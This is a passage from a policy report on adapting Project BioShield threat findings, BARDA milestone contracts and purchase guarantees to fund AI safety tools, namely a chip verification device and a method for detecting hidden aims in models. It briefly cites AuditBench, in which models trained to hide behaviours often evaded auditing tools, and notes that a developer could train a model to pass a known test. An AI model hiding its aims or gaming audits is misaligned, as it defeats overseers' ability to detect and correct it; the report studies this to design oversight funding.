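A material threat determination works much more slowly, and the government uses it to tell Congress and potential suppliers that it may want a product in the years ahead. A company deciding whether to develop example A, the device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running, would learn nothing from a secret warning to the President. The government could have both, and could treat repeated warnings about the same danger as evidence for a formal finding. But CAISI+ would not replace a purchasing programme, and BioShield remains the main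 guide to how an AI threat finding would be designed.

### What an AI finding would name

Anthrax is easy to name in a threat finding because the same bacterium causes it every year. The scope of the finding is clear, and scientists can test drugs against the bacterium. AI has no obvious equivalent. A finding about a particular model would soon be out of date and would single out one company, while a finding about "advanced AI" would be broad enough to justify almost any purchase.

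Officials could instead name a capability, such as helping someone with little training plan a biological attack. They could test for it with the "uplift" trials described by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which measure how much more harm people could do with an AI system than without it. In these trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. But the finding would not show what to buy, since the best protection might be a filter on the model, better screening of DNA orders, or a vaccine.

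The government could instead name a failure of oversight as the threat, for instance that nobody outside an AI company can verify which model it is running. That would suit examples A and B very well, but it treats the lack of a tool as the threat, as if Homeland Security had declared the lack of an anthrax vaccine a material threat without first asking how dangerous anthrax was. Anyone selling a safety tool could then ask for a finding that the country lacked it.

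The best option is probably to name a type of incident, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a leading AI model and using it to attack hospitals. Officials could describe how the incident might happen and estimate how many people it would hurt. They would not have to decide in advance whether the answer was a more secure data centre, a tracking device or something else. A second official would consider failures of oversight at the next step, when deciding which tools the country needed to prevent the incident.

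An AI program that required a threat finding would share a weakness with BioShield, because officials can't name an incident that nobody has imagined. The problem may well be worse for AI, where officials have much less experience to draw on. That is a good reason to reserve some money for research that does not depend on a finding.

### Who would decide, and on what evidence

BioShield separates the department that identifies threats from the department that buys products. For AI, the Homeland Security Secretary could make the threat finding, with technical advice from CAISI and the intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Secretary could decide which tools to buy. The two roles would be less separate than they appear if Homeland Security lacked its own experts and had to accept CAISI's advice. Even so, this arrangement would be better than letting CAISI declare a threat and then receive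 the money to deal with it.

AI companies would complicate the decision, because the finding would describe a danger from their products. These companies are very rich and might fear that regulation would follow. Some might also hope to sell the government a solution. No company has a reason to object when the government calls anthrax a threat, because none makes it for sale.

The companies would hold much of the evidence too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. If officials had to rely on voluntary cooperation, companies could influence a finding by choosing what to show them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the White House study whether the government needs new powers, such as the power to require incident reports, issue subpoenas or guarantee itself access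 to models for safety tests. Such powers would make an AI threat finding much more credible.

Officials would also need to decide how much evidence to require. In BioShield's early years, Homeland Security scientists assessed whether a terrorist could obtain, produce and spread an agent, and estimated how many people a plausible attack would expose. If the consequences were bad enough, the Secretary issued a finding, even without intelligence that someone was planning an attack.

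The department also carries out periodic risk assessments, which the Congressional Research Service describes as distinct from material threat determinations. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, reports that the department finished its first bioterrorism assessment in January 2006. The assessment used a probabilistic method, which tried to estimate both the likelihood of different attacks and the damage they would do, and the method's design caused debate.

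Probabilities would be even harder to estimate for an AI incident that has never happened, so a scenario is the more practical basis for an AI finding. But someone with enough imagination can write a plausible scenario about almost anything. A sensible rule would require officials to have evidence that each important step in the scenario is feasible, and to publish as much of their reasoning as secrecy allows. In a scenario about a biological attack, for example, an uplift trial would support one step by showing that a model can help someone make a better plan, but officials would need other evidence that the person could carry it out.

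### How long a finding would last

A material threat determination has no expiry date. The two secretaries must send Congress all the current findings by 15 March each year, but they do not have to justify each one again, which is reasonable for anthrax.

A threat finding with no expiry date would suit AI poorly. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, the results of uplift trials changed within months as companies released new generations of models. A danger could grow quickly, or companies could fix it themselves and leave the government paying for a tool that nobody needed. An AI finding might therefore lapse after two years unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence, though two years is only a guess at a suitable period. The Federation of American Scientists allows longer in its own proposal, under which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal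 programmes for Congress, would independently assess CAISI+ after three years.

Short-lived findings could deter the companies they were meant to attract. Few would begin a three-year hardware project if the government's reason for buying the product might disappear after two. To solve this, an expired finding should prevent new contracts but leave existing ones in force. The government would then sometimes have to buy a tool after the danger had passed, but companies could rely on its promise to buy.

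### Applying the finding to example A

For example A, the named incident might be a state or company secretly developing a dangerous AI model in violation of an international agreement. The finding should describe the conduct without naming a country, just as BioShield names anthrax but not the enemy who might use it. Naming a country could make the agreement harder to negotiate.

But no such agreement exists yet. Officials could still find that secret development of dangerous AI would threaten the country, but they would have more trouble showing that the device was necessary. Its value would depend on whether other states agreed to install it, and human inspectors could do part of its job. Officials would also have to ask whether the device lacked a commercial market, and the case for a government purchase would be weaker if IFP is right that businesses want it.

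BioShield's optional call for a new product might be more useful here than the threat finding. IFP wants the industry to agree on common standards, and the government could help by issuing a public call that specifies what the device must be able to prove, how well it must resist tampering, and roughly how many the government would buy at what price. Chipmakers and data centre operators would then have a common target before the government signed a contract. The quantity would be very uncertain, though, because it would depend on how many data centres an agreement covered.

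### Applying the finding to example B

Example B, the method that shows whether a model has hidden aims, would need a different finding. The named incident might be an AI model with access to important computer systems pursuing an aim its developer failed to detect and causing damage on a national scale.

Some of the evidence for a threat finding already exists. *AuditBench* trained models to hide particular behaviours, and even the best tool for uncovering them often failed. This is fairly strong evidence that a developer could miss a hidden aim, but much weaker evidence that a model would acquire a dangerous aim without anybody training it to, or that it could then do enough damage to affect national security. Officials would need separate evidence for the last two claims.

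Even if the government made the threat finding, a purchase would probably not follow soon. BioShield requires that a product be likely to qualify for approval within ten years. AI has no equivalent of FDA approval, and ten years is far too long to wait for a tool that must keep up with new models. The *AuditBench* results would not justify much confidence that a tool could qualify on any shorter timetable.

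Setting a quantity is also a problem. The government can order millions of doses of a vaccine, but it needs only one copy of a method, so it might instead order a number of audits or pay once for a method that met a published standard. At present, a finding about hidden aims would be a better reason to fund the development of example B than to promise to buy it.

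## Paying for late-stage development in steps

BARDA's development contracts release money one stage at a time. This lets the government support a product that may well fail, such as example B, without first promising to buy it.

### How a company gets a development contract

BARDA has kept a call for proposals open in one form or another since 2008. It lists dozens of problems it wants help with, from anthrax antitoxins to software that uses AI to improve ultrasound images. BARDA's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) restricts the call to research and development, so a company can't use it to sell BARDA a finished product or to pay for a factory.

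BARDA encourages companies to begin with a "TechWatch" meeting, where they present their technology to BARDA's scientists and contracting staff and officials from other agencies. A company can ask for a meeting even if its product doesn't fit BARDA's current list of priorities. If it wants to apply, it first calls the official responsible for the relevant problem, who can advise against applying before it spends much on paperwork. It then submits a short summary with a rough cost. If BARDA likes the summary, it invites a full proposal, which a panel of experts judges first on its fit with BARDA's priorities, then on scientific merit, and then on the company's ability to do the work. Even a good rating doesn't guarantee a contract, because the money may run out or the two sides may not agree on terms.

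The summary must state the product's technology readiness level, a numbered measure of its maturity. A company can claim a level only after finishing every activity in it, and BARDA sets a minimum level for each problem. These rules keep most early research out of a programme meant for late-stage work.

The application process is slow. According to *BARDA's Modernized BAA*, a guide for applicants by the consultancy EverGlade, BARDA aims to answer within 120 days of receiving a company's summary and within another 120 days of receiving its proposal. A company could therefore wait eight months before negotiations began, and BARDA does not reimburse the cost of applying.

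### How much of the money is certain

In September 2026 BARDA awarded the drug company Scynexis a contract to develop SCY-247, a treatment for invasive fungal infections. The contract is worth up to $214 million and is meant to take the drug as far as an application for FDA approval, according to The Biotech Times' *SCYNEXIS wins $214m BARDA contract to develop SCY-247 antifungal* (2026). Russo (2026) also gives the $214 million figure in *Scynexis bags $214M BARDA contract for antifungal development*. By October Scynexis had completed only early safety trials, and it planned to start the next phase in 2027, according to The Biotech Times' *SCYNEXIS completes Phase 1 IV study of SCY-247 antifungal* (2026).

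In other BARDA contracts, the agency may firmly commit only a small part of the maximum value. In September 2024, the Swiss company Basilea signed an agreement to develop new antifungal and antibacterial drugs, worth up to $268 million over as long as 12 years. BARDA committed $29 million at signing and another $64 million in two later rounds. Basilea (2026) announced a further $30 million in July 2026, which BARDA released after the company had enrolled enough patients in its late-stage trials of the antifungal fosmanogepix. That brought BARDA's commitment to $123 million, or 46% of the maximum, nearly two years after signing.

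BARDA began a second Basilea contract, for an oral antibiotic, with an even smaller commitment of $6 million and made the other $153 million depend on milestones, according to RTTNews' *Basilea secures up to US$159 mln through BARDA contract*. Edison Group's *Sparks commentary*, a note for investors, reports that the commitment had grown to $30.8 million in four rounds by summer 2026. BARDA committed $58 million over two years to a flu drug from Cidara Therapeutics, with options for another $281 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Cidara snares up to $339M from BARDA*.

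So at signing, BARDA firmly committed 4% of the maximum in one of these contracts, 11% in another and 17% in the third. An AI programme on this model would promise a developer only the first instalment.

### What happens at a gate

The points at which BARDA decides whether to continue funding a project are often called gates. Basilea passed its latest gate by enrolling patients, which showed that the trial was on schedule but not that the drug worked. Enrollment is a sensible milestone for a drug trial, because stopping halfway would waste the money already spent and the results will come at the end.

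BARDA's agreement with Basilea doesn't have to end if a drug fails. The two can jointly add or remove drugs depending on how well the drugs perform and how risky they look, according to Pharmaceutical Tech's *Basilea enters into agreement with BARDA to develop novel antifungals and antibacterials*. This makes it easier for both sides to admit that a drug isn't working.

But a company can meet every milestone and still lose its funding, because the later money depends on "BARDA choosing to extend the contract" (Fierce Biotech, *Basilea secures $39M from BARDA as part of long-term antifungal funding plan*).

 

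The government can also change its mind about a whole field. In 2025 BARDA ended 22 investments in mRNA vaccines, and the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said these vaccines did not protect effectively against infections like COVID and flu. Three years earlier, IFP's *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022) had called Moderna's mRNA vaccine, which BARDA helped to develop, the biggest single success against COVID. A company can do good work and still lose its funding in this way. An AI safety programme would face the same risk, since governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

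### Sharing costs and expertise

BARDA expects most applicants to pay part of the cost. Under its rules, a company's share should depend on how much the work is likely to improve its expertise, capability or competitive position. A company that expects little or no benefit can ask BARDA to pay everything.

Basilea pays about 40% of the costs under its first agreement, or roughly $180 million if BARDA spends the full $268 million. BARDA may pay a larger share under the antibiotic contract, because Edison Group reports that Basilea's managers expect BARDA's money to cover the late-stage costs in full.

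The rule would be useful for AI, where the government could easily pay for work that companies would have done anyway. An AI company that wanted to use example B on its own models would benefit substantially and should pay a large share of the cost. A small nonprofit developing the same method for outside auditors might pay nothing. But officials would have to estimate the benefit, and applicants would have an incentive to understate it.

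BARDA also supplies expertise. Sandeep Patel told Statecraft that government clinical trial specialists "constantly advise" companies on how to design and run trials, and that manufacturing experts join a project if it needs them. Officials who have followed the work closely can judge better than outsiders whether a company has met a milestone. But they may become reluctant to stop a project they helped design, so it would be wise to have someone else take part in the decision.

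### DRIVe and its investment fund

Patel ran BARDA's Division of Research, Innovation, and Ventures (DRIVe), which supports newer and riskier technology than the rest of BARDA. It exists partly because official threat lists can be incomplete. DRIVe has paid for work on sepsis, a dangerous reaction that many infections can cause, and on tests that could identify a germ nobody has seen before. It also adapts existing products. Patel thinks agencies modelled on DARPA would dismiss many such projects because the technology is not new enough.

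DRIVe's annual budget grew from $25–30 million to about $100 million during Patel's four years there, and its staff grew from 10–15 people to about 60. It had around 14 programmes with at least five projects each, so its budget averaged at most about $1.4 million per project a year. For projects this small, DRIVe has used a simpler call, BARDA's *DRIVE EZ BAA Amendment 001*, which lets it choose winners from short abstracts.

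DRIVe also set up an investment fund with private partners. In the model Patel describes, the government might provide half of a $500 million fund and private investors the rest. The fund invests in companies as a venture capital firm would, but only in technology relevant to BARDA's mission, and it reinvests any returns. Patel gives mRNA technology as an example of a good investment, because it can produce vaccines that have a commercial market as well as those that don't, such as an Ebola vaccine.

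A similar fund might suit example A if businesses want the device, as IFP expects. It would suit example B less well, because anyone can copy a published auditing method. If the fund's returns depended on selling tools to AI companies, it would also have a conflict of interest, because its managers might avoid tools that those companies don't want used on them.

Size could be another problem. IFP argued in 2022 that DRIVe, which then had $76 million a year, was too small to attract the most promising biotech companies. In 2021, the investment firm Fidelity alone put an average of more than twice that sum into each of 31 biotech funding rounds. Leading AI companies are far richer than those biotech companies, so an AI safety fund of DRIVe's size would have to concentrate on small firms and nonprofits.

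Patel says recipients' main worry is what funding will follow if they succeed, and that milestone contracts only partly settle it. Patel also says private investors are more willing to join in when they can see what later funding might be available. A BioShield purchase may follow for a drug, but a researcher with a promising AI safety tool usually has no later stage of funding to expect. A programme that offered only a first grant would not solve that problem.

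### What "late-stage" could mean for an AI safety tool

Drug developers and BARDA roughly agree on which work comes early and which comes late. AI safety has no equally settled sequence, but one modelled on BARDA's readiness levels might have five steps.

| Step | Example A: the verification device | Example B: the method for finding hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| Research result | A design and an analysis of its security | A paper showing success on specially trained models |
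| Prototype | A device that works on a few chips | Software that another team can run |
| Trial on a current model | The device monitors a large training run while hired attackers try to defeat it | Auditors search copies of a leading model that another team has trained to hide something |
| Deployment inside an AI company | Installation across a working data centre | A routine check before each release |
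| Maintained product | New versions for new chips | New tests and repairs as models change |

Advanced development, in BARDA's sense, would begin after the prototype, so neither example is ready for it. IFP's proposed hardware programme would take example A only as far as a mature prototype. Other teams can already run the *AuditBench* software, but it is still unreliable even on models that researchers altered for testing. A programme that copied BARDA's entry rules exactly might at first have almost nothing to fund.

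For example A, deployment is probably the most expensive step. In IFP's design, every chip needs its own extra hardware, so the cost rises with the size of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues' taps might be cheaper to install, since one set covers a group of chips. With either design, an operator would have to interrupt profitable work to fit the equipment, and would first want proof that it didn't slow the chips down.

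For example B, the expensive step is the trial on a current model. *AuditBench* needed dozens of altered versions of one model. Doing the same with a leading company's newest model would take much more computing power, and the method's developer would need permission to alter the model. Once the method worked, putting it into routine use would be comparatively cheap, but at least part of the trial would have to be repeated whenever a new model differed enough from the last.

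### Gates or a consortium

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon instead proposes an AI safety research consortium of government bodies, universities and AI companies. DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, would lead it. The companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to the results and shared rights to inventions. They could sell whatever came out of the work, and the government could use it freely for its own purposes.

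Kraprayoon would also match the type of funding to the maturity of the technology. Small, fast grants would pay for basic research, while more mature projects could get advance purchase commitments or go to independent teams formed to solve one technical problem. Agencies would use prizes and "other transaction" agreements, the flexible contracts of the kind BARDA has with Basilea.

BARDA already uses prizes for early work. In August 2026, ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) named nine teams to receive $2.5 million each to look for drugs that work against several related viruses. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million for reaching milestones, out of $150 million for the whole competition. Seven of the nine winners are universities or other research institutions, which might have struggled to meet the entry requirements for a large development contract.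 An AI version could use prizes for the first two steps in the table and contracts for the later ones.

The consortium is better than BARDA's system at getting researchers access to models, which BARDA has never needed to arrange, but worse at deciding what happens to a project once it has begun. Kraprayoon matches funding to a project's maturity but does not explain who would decide that a project had outgrown its fast grant, or how it would get the next grant. The two systems could be combined, with a consortium providing access to models and a separate body deciding at each gate whether to continue a project.

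That body should be separate from the consortium, whose companies would have an interest in the outcome. Giving those companies early access to a tool that protects models from theft is harmless. But if a company knew the method behind a test such as example B in advance, it could train its model to pass, perhaps without meaning to, and the test would then reveal less about the model.

Both arrangements would need skilled government staff. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship programme that would recruit early-career researchers for fixed terms to award small grants, at a cost of about $40 million a year including the grants. Patel found that DRIVe could also attract experienced people from industry if it didn't expect them to stay for life, and wants the government to offer more of them terms of four or five years. An AI programme would need some of these experienced recruits, even though young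 researchers may be excellent judges of small grants, because deciding to stop a $30 million hardware project takes experience of projects that failed.

### Drug timetables and AI timetables

Basilea expects to start the final trial of its antibiotic in early 2027 and to have the main results around early 2029. The bacteria it targets will still exist then. AI companies release new models within months, so a safety method that worked on the leading model when the method's developer applied to BARDA might need to work on a different model by the time BARDA replied.

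An AI programme could shorten the wait by choosing projects from short abstracts, as DRIVe does. Its milestones could also require a tool to work on the newest available model rather than on one named in the contract. Developers would then take on more risk, because a new release could break a tool just before a test, but the government would avoid paying for tools that worked only on obsolete models.

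Very frequent gates would create a hiring problem, because few good engineers will leave a secure job for a project that the government might cancel at any quarterly review. The government might do better to guarantee two years of funding and use the quarterly reviews to change the plan. It would then decide whether to stop only at the end of the two years or after a clear failure. Example A could stay closer to BARDA's timetable because hardware takes years to design and make, although each new generation of chips might still force changes.

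### Trials that need someone else's model

A BARDA contract mainly involves the government and a company that controls its own drug. The company has to persuade hospitals and patients to take part in trials, but a single hospital usually cannot block the project. The developer of an AI safety tool may depend on one of a handful of AI companies for the model, the computing power or the data centre. That company would not have signed the contract, and it might be the one the tool was meant to check.

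Money alone may not persuade an AI company to cooperate with a trial. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to expose its most valuable property for a few million, especially if the trial might embarrass it. Tool developers could run early trials on models that anyone can download, but success there would not prove that a method worked on a more capable private model.

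The government could reduce this risk by withholding money for a trial until an AI company had agreed in writing to provide access. The agreement would need to cover how long access lasted, whether the developer could alter the model, and who could publish the results. If no company agreed, the project would stop before the most expensive stage, and the government would have learned that it needed a legal power to require access more than another development contract.

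## How a guaranteed purchase changes a developer's decision

Project BioShield's promise to buy a finished product can make a project worth starting when it would otherwise lose money on average. The promise does not make the product more likely to work, so someone still has to bear the cost if it fails.

### What the contract fixes

A BioShield contract fixes the quantity and price up to ten years ahead, and the company normally has to deliver before it gets paid. Under the U.S. Code, the health department can advance up to 10% of the contract's value if a project needs money sooner, but the company must repay the advance if it fails to perform. Milestone payments are each worth 5% of the contract, up to half of the total, and the company can keep them.

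Bavarian Nordic signed the first BioShield contract with milestone payments in June 2007. HHS agreed to pay $500 million for 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people with weak immune systems. According to HHS's *Project BioShield Annual Report to Congress*, the department approved a 10% advance that October and made the first milestone payment in December. By 2014, HHS had committed $652 million for 24 million doses, according to the Congressional Research Service.

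The department can add other terms to suit the product. It can pay less for a drug that the FDA has not yet approved and raise the price if the FDA approves it, even for doses already in the stockpile. This gives the company a reason to finish its trials. The department can also make one company the government's only supplier for a while, or pay it to keep spare factory capacity in the United States. If several companies have contracts for the same product, it can pay a premium to whichever delivers first.

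The purchase is not fully guaranteed. It depends on Congress providing the money, and the government can still cancel the contract for its own convenience, because the Code leaves the ordinary rules for doing so in place. If that happens, the company can normally claim payment for the work it has done, but not all the profit it expected.

### A worked example

Drug companies compare projects by their net present value, as *A critical analysis of the review on antimicrobial resistance report* explains. They add up expected costs and revenues, adjust for the chance of failure, and value future money less than money today because capital is expensive.

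A hypothetical company is considering developing a new treatment for radiation sickness. It would spend $100 million now on early trials, which have an 80% chance of success. If they succeed, it would spend another $100 million in year 4 on final trials, which have a 50% chance. If those succeed, it could sell the treatment to the government for $800 million in year 8. The company discounts future money at 10% a year. This example leaves out manufacturing costs to keep the arithmetic simple.

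The value of the project today is:

V = −C₀ − p₁C₄/(1 + r)⁴ + p₁p₂gS/(1 + r)⁸

Here C₀ and C₄ are the two costs, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of passing the two sets of trials, r is the discount rate and S is the sale. The remaining letter, g, is the chance that the government will buy a treatment that works. Without a contract, suppose the company puts g at 0.5. In millions of dollars, that gives:

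V = −100 − (0.8 × 100)/1.1⁴ + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 800)/1.1⁸ ≈ −80

A purchase guarantee raises g to 1. In a further version, the government pays $200 million of the $800 million in year 4, after the early trials succeed, and the other $600 million on delivery.

| Present value, $ million | No promise | Guarantee | Guarantee with milestone payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | −100 | −100 | −100 |
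| Final trials | −55 | −55 | −55 |
| Milestone payment | 0 | 0 | +109 |
| Payment on delivery | +75 | +149 | +112 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | −80 | −5 | +67 |

The company would be wise to turn the project down without some kind of promise, even though an $800 million sale would cover the trials four times over. Waiting eight years reduces the sale's value to $373 million in today's money, and the 40% chance of passing both sets of trials reduces its expected value to $149 million. The guarantee is worth $75 million to the company on the day it signs, though the government spends nothing that day. Even with the guarantee, the company would lose slightly on average, and it would need a price of about $829 million to break even.

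The milestone payment adds $72 million to the project's value without raising the total price. About half of that gain comes from receiving the $200 million four years earlier, and the other half from keeping it if the final trials fail. (Under the Code, a payment this large would have to cover five separate 5% milestones.)

The government takes on the risks that the company no longer bears. The guarantee creates a 20% chance that the government will have to pay $800 million for a treatment it would otherwise have declined to buy. Adding the milestone payment creates a 40% chance that it will spend $200 million and get no treatment. The addition also raises the government's expected spending, before discounting, from $320 million under the guarantee alone to $400 million.

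The government could avoid paying for failures by offering a higher price on delivery instead of milestone payments. But it would have to offer nearly $1.2 billion to make the project equally attractive, and its expected spending would rise to $474 million. Milestone payments are cheaper on average because the company needs so much compensation for waiting to be paid. The higher price is safer if the government cares most about not paying for a failed product.

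The guarantee also has to come early. Once the company has passed the early trials, finishing the project is worth about $37 million in year-4 money, even if there is only a 50% chance that the government will buy. A guarantee at that point would mostly reward the company for work it would have done anyway. The government therefore gets the most from a guarantee made before those trials, when it knows least about the product and is most likely to choose badly.

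### What went wrong with VaxGen

VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, won an $879 million BioShield contract for a new anthrax vaccine in November 2004. The licensed vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months, and government scientists wanted one that needed no more than three. *Project Bioshield* (Government Accountability Office [GAO], 2007) examines why the contract failed.

One department official put the chance of success at 80–90%, while a key official at VaxGen put it at 10–15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage usually had about a 30% chance and was five to eight years from completion. Before any discount for time or costs, the contract's expected value to VaxGen was roughly $700–790 million on the department official's estimate and $90–130 million on the VaxGen official's.

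VaxGen officials said they accepted because they expected the department to be flexible about the deadline. A small company may also have less to lose from a project that is unlikely to succeed than a large one with other profitable drugs to work on. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* says that BioShield was supposed to attract the big drug companies, but "little companies like VaxGen jumped in."

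VaxGen was supposed to deliver 25 million doses within two years, but it had not finished its second stage of trials or even the stability tests from an earlier research contract. Its staff never exceeded 120, and its chief scientist left at a critical point. The department extended the deadline in May 2006. That November, the FDA blocked the next trial because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine would remain stable, and the department cancelled the contract in December.

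The requirements had also changed. Seven months after the award, the FDA issued draft guidance on the evidence it would want before allowing the use of an unlicensed product in an emergency. NIH officials had assumed that a BioShield vaccine would need to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but the guidance seemed to call for 85–90%. Because the price was fixed, VaxGen had to pay for the extra tests itself. Meanwhile, the department had bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that its vaccine would be used only after those doses ran out.

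The department disputed much of this account. It said that experts had rigorously compared four bidders, that the anthrax attacks had made the need urgent, and that any drug developer is responsible for finding out what the FDA requires. The last point is fair, because VaxGen did not ask the FDA about emergency use until December 2005, more than a year after signing. But it does not explain why the department agreed to a two-year deadline before anyone knew what VaxGen would have to prove about the vaccine.

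Payment on delivery limited the government's loss to about $2 million. If VaxGen had earned the maximum milestone payments under the later rules and then failed, the government could have lost nearly $440 million.

But the government lost two years, and the order may have made the vaccine less likely to succeed. NIH was still funding VaxGen's development work when the department placed the order. NIH later cancelled several later-stage milestones to free up money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet. The department denied that its order had displaced NIH's support. In 2014 BioShield still had no vaccine of the new type.

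GAO concluded that a fixed price is appropriate when the remaining uncertainties are small, or when both sides can reasonably estimate their cost. NIH's earlier contracts reimbursed VaxGen's costs, which suited an unfinished vaccine much better. HHS became more careful in the next year or so. It reports that it ended one competition without a purchase because no bidder had a product that was mature enough and met the requirements.

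### One buyer and few suppliers

After VaxGen failed, the government depended on Emergent BioSolutions, the only maker of the licensed anthrax vaccine. In September 2007 it ordered another 18.75 million doses from Emergent for $448 million, without competition. The price was about $24 a dose in 2005, 2006 and 2007, so Emergent does not seem to have used its position to raise it. The greater danger was that the government had no other supplier if something went wrong at Emergent.

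NIH had tried to avoid this problem by also paying a British company, Avecia, to develop a new anthrax vaccine, but the BioShield order went to VaxGen alone. If two projects like the one in the worked example succeed or fail independently, backing both raises the chance that at least one will succeed from 40% to 64%. If the government promised each company a full order, though, it would have a 16% chance of paying $1.6 billion for twice as much as it needed. It could instead split the order and offer a premium for early delivery, but a smaller order might not persuade either company to start.

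Suppliers are scarce partly because they have few customers. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, the United States accounts for more than half of the world's biodefence market and is the only country whose demand could justify developing a new smallpox vaccine. The US had no interest in buying another type, so Tonix, a company developing one, had little prospect of finishing it. In the worked example, g would be close to zero, and no other customer could make up for the missing US demand.

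### The Covid vaccine purchases of 2020

Operation Warp Speed, the joint programme of the US health and defence departments for Covid vaccines, had a much wider choice. Its officials narrowed about 100 possible vaccines down to 14 and then eight, according to WGCU (2021). GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) reports that between March and November 2020 the government awarded six companies an estimated $12.8 billion in total to develop vaccines and supply an initial 100 million doses each.

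| Company | Value of initial order | When the government paid | US emergency authorisation by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after FDA clearance | Yes |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Yes |
| Janssen | $1 billion | At milestones | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | No |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | No |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | No |

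Pfizer's terms were close to those of the original BioShield contracts. Moncef Slaoui, the scientist who helped lead the programme, recalled that Pfizer did not want money up front but wanted "the assurance that there would be a marketplace" for a vaccine that worked. If Pfizer had abandoned the vaccine because it was unsafe or ineffective, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost. Pfizer began manufacturing the first 100 million doses while its trials were still running, according to the Department of Defense. So payment on delivery can work well for a company that can afford its own trials and factories.

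Moderna needed more help, so the government gave it $430 million for development in April 2020 and then agreed to pay $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The government paid Moderna in instalments as the work progressed.

The two approaches cost the government almost the same. By March 2021 it had ordered 300 million doses from each company. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) puts Pfizer's contracts at $5.97 billion, and Moderna's at $4.94 billion plus $954 million for development. That comes to $19.90 a dose for Pfizer and $19.65 for Moderna. If both vaccines had failed, the government would have owed Pfizer nothing, but it would already have spent much of the money committed to Moderna.

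In return for taking that risk, the government got access to the factories of Moderna and the four other companies that took development money, so officials could spot problems early. These five also agreed to license their vaccines to another manufacturer that could supply the government in cases such as bankruptcy or a decision to stop production. Pfizer refused, and officials had little leverage because they had not paid for its research.

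Some of the vaccines that the US government ordered in advance were of little use to Americans. In early 2022, three still had no US authorisation, and the government had not decided what to do with the doses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*. The three orders totalled 500 million doses, and their sizes match the orders placed with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose contracts were worth about $4.8 billion. Ordering them was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work, and a few billion dollars was little compared with the cost of a longer pandemic.

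Ordering too little can also be a mistake. In December 2020, TIME reported that the United States might not have committed to enough COVID-19 vaccine doses to stay ahead of other rich countries. The government bought another 100 million doses from Pfizer that month.

The Covid contracts are good evidence that purchase promises and milestone payments can speed up work on a product that everybody wants, but weaker evidence about products like an anthrax vaccine. Pfizer could expect other governments to buy its vaccine even if the United States did not, and it got authorisation only about five months after signing its contract. At a 10% discount rate, a five-month wait reduces the value of a payment by 4%, while an eight-year wait reduces it by 53%.

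### Purchase terms for example A

Example A, the device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running, could fit a purchase contract because the government can count the devices it buys. IFP doesn't propose a purchase, so the contract's terms would have to come from BioShield and the Covid contracts.

The VaxGen failure suggests waiting to promise a purchase until a prototype has survived serious attempts to break it. IFP's proposed research programme could pay for building and testing the prototype. The worked example suggests promising earlier, but a late promise would still help, because a company with a good prototype might otherwise have no customer for the finished device.

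The government should set a price for each chip the equipment covers, because a price for each device would reward designs that need many devices.

The quantity is harder to set without an international agreement, but the government could follow the model of Moderna's contract, which combined a firm order for 100 million doses with options for 400 million more. The firm order for the device in example A could cover the government's own AI data centres, where the device would be useful without any agreement. The government would exercise the options if it signed an agreement, and in the meantime it could pay the manufacturer to keep spare capacity ready.

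The firm order would have to be large enough to change the company's decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that finishing the device cost $60 million now and had a 50% chance of producing something the government could accept in four years. At a 10% discount rate, the company would need a firm order worth about $176 million on top of its manufacturing costs to break even. If it could sell only after an agreement, and thought an agreement had a 20% chance of happening, the order would have to be worth nearly $880 million. A government that refuses to commit to a minimum purchase may well have to offer a far higher price.

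Milestone payments could follow the BioShield pattern of 5% each, up to half of the total. A company might earn one when hired attackers failed to defeat the device, and another when the device had run on a working cluster for a month without slowing the chips. The contract should specify the generation of chips, what the device must prove about them, and the acceptance test. If officials later wanted the device to work on newer chips, they would pay an agreed sum for the change. VaxGen had no such protection when the evidence it had to provide changed.

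Two suppliers with different designs would be worth paying for, since a hidden flaw in a single design could let operators cheat everywhere at once. Both contracts should also include the Covid licensing clause and extend it to takeovers. An AI company could easily afford to buy a small manufacturer whose device it disliked, and the government would then need the right to have someone else make the device.

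If IFP is right that businesses want the device, an advance market commitment might be better than a direct purchase. *Incentives for new antibiotics* describes a version for vaccines in which sponsors guarantee a price, say $15 a dose, up to a total of $3 billion. Each country decides whether to buy the vaccine and pays a small part of the price, and the sponsors pay the rest. In example A, data centre operators would decide whether to buy the device and pay part of the price, and the government would pay the rest.

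This would protect the government from buying devices that nobody wanted. But the manufacturer would still bear the risk that operators wouldn't want them, so it would do little for a device whose main purpose was to check on those operators.

### Why example B resists a price and a quantity

Example B, the method that shows whether a model has hidden aims, is much harder to buy in advance, partly because nobody can confidently estimate its chance of success. Suppose a team would need $20 million now and three years to develop a reliable method. At a 10% discount rate, the team would break even with a promised payment of $53 million if its chance of success was 50%, but it would need $532 million if the chance was 5%. An official setting the price would be guessing, and the team might know little more.

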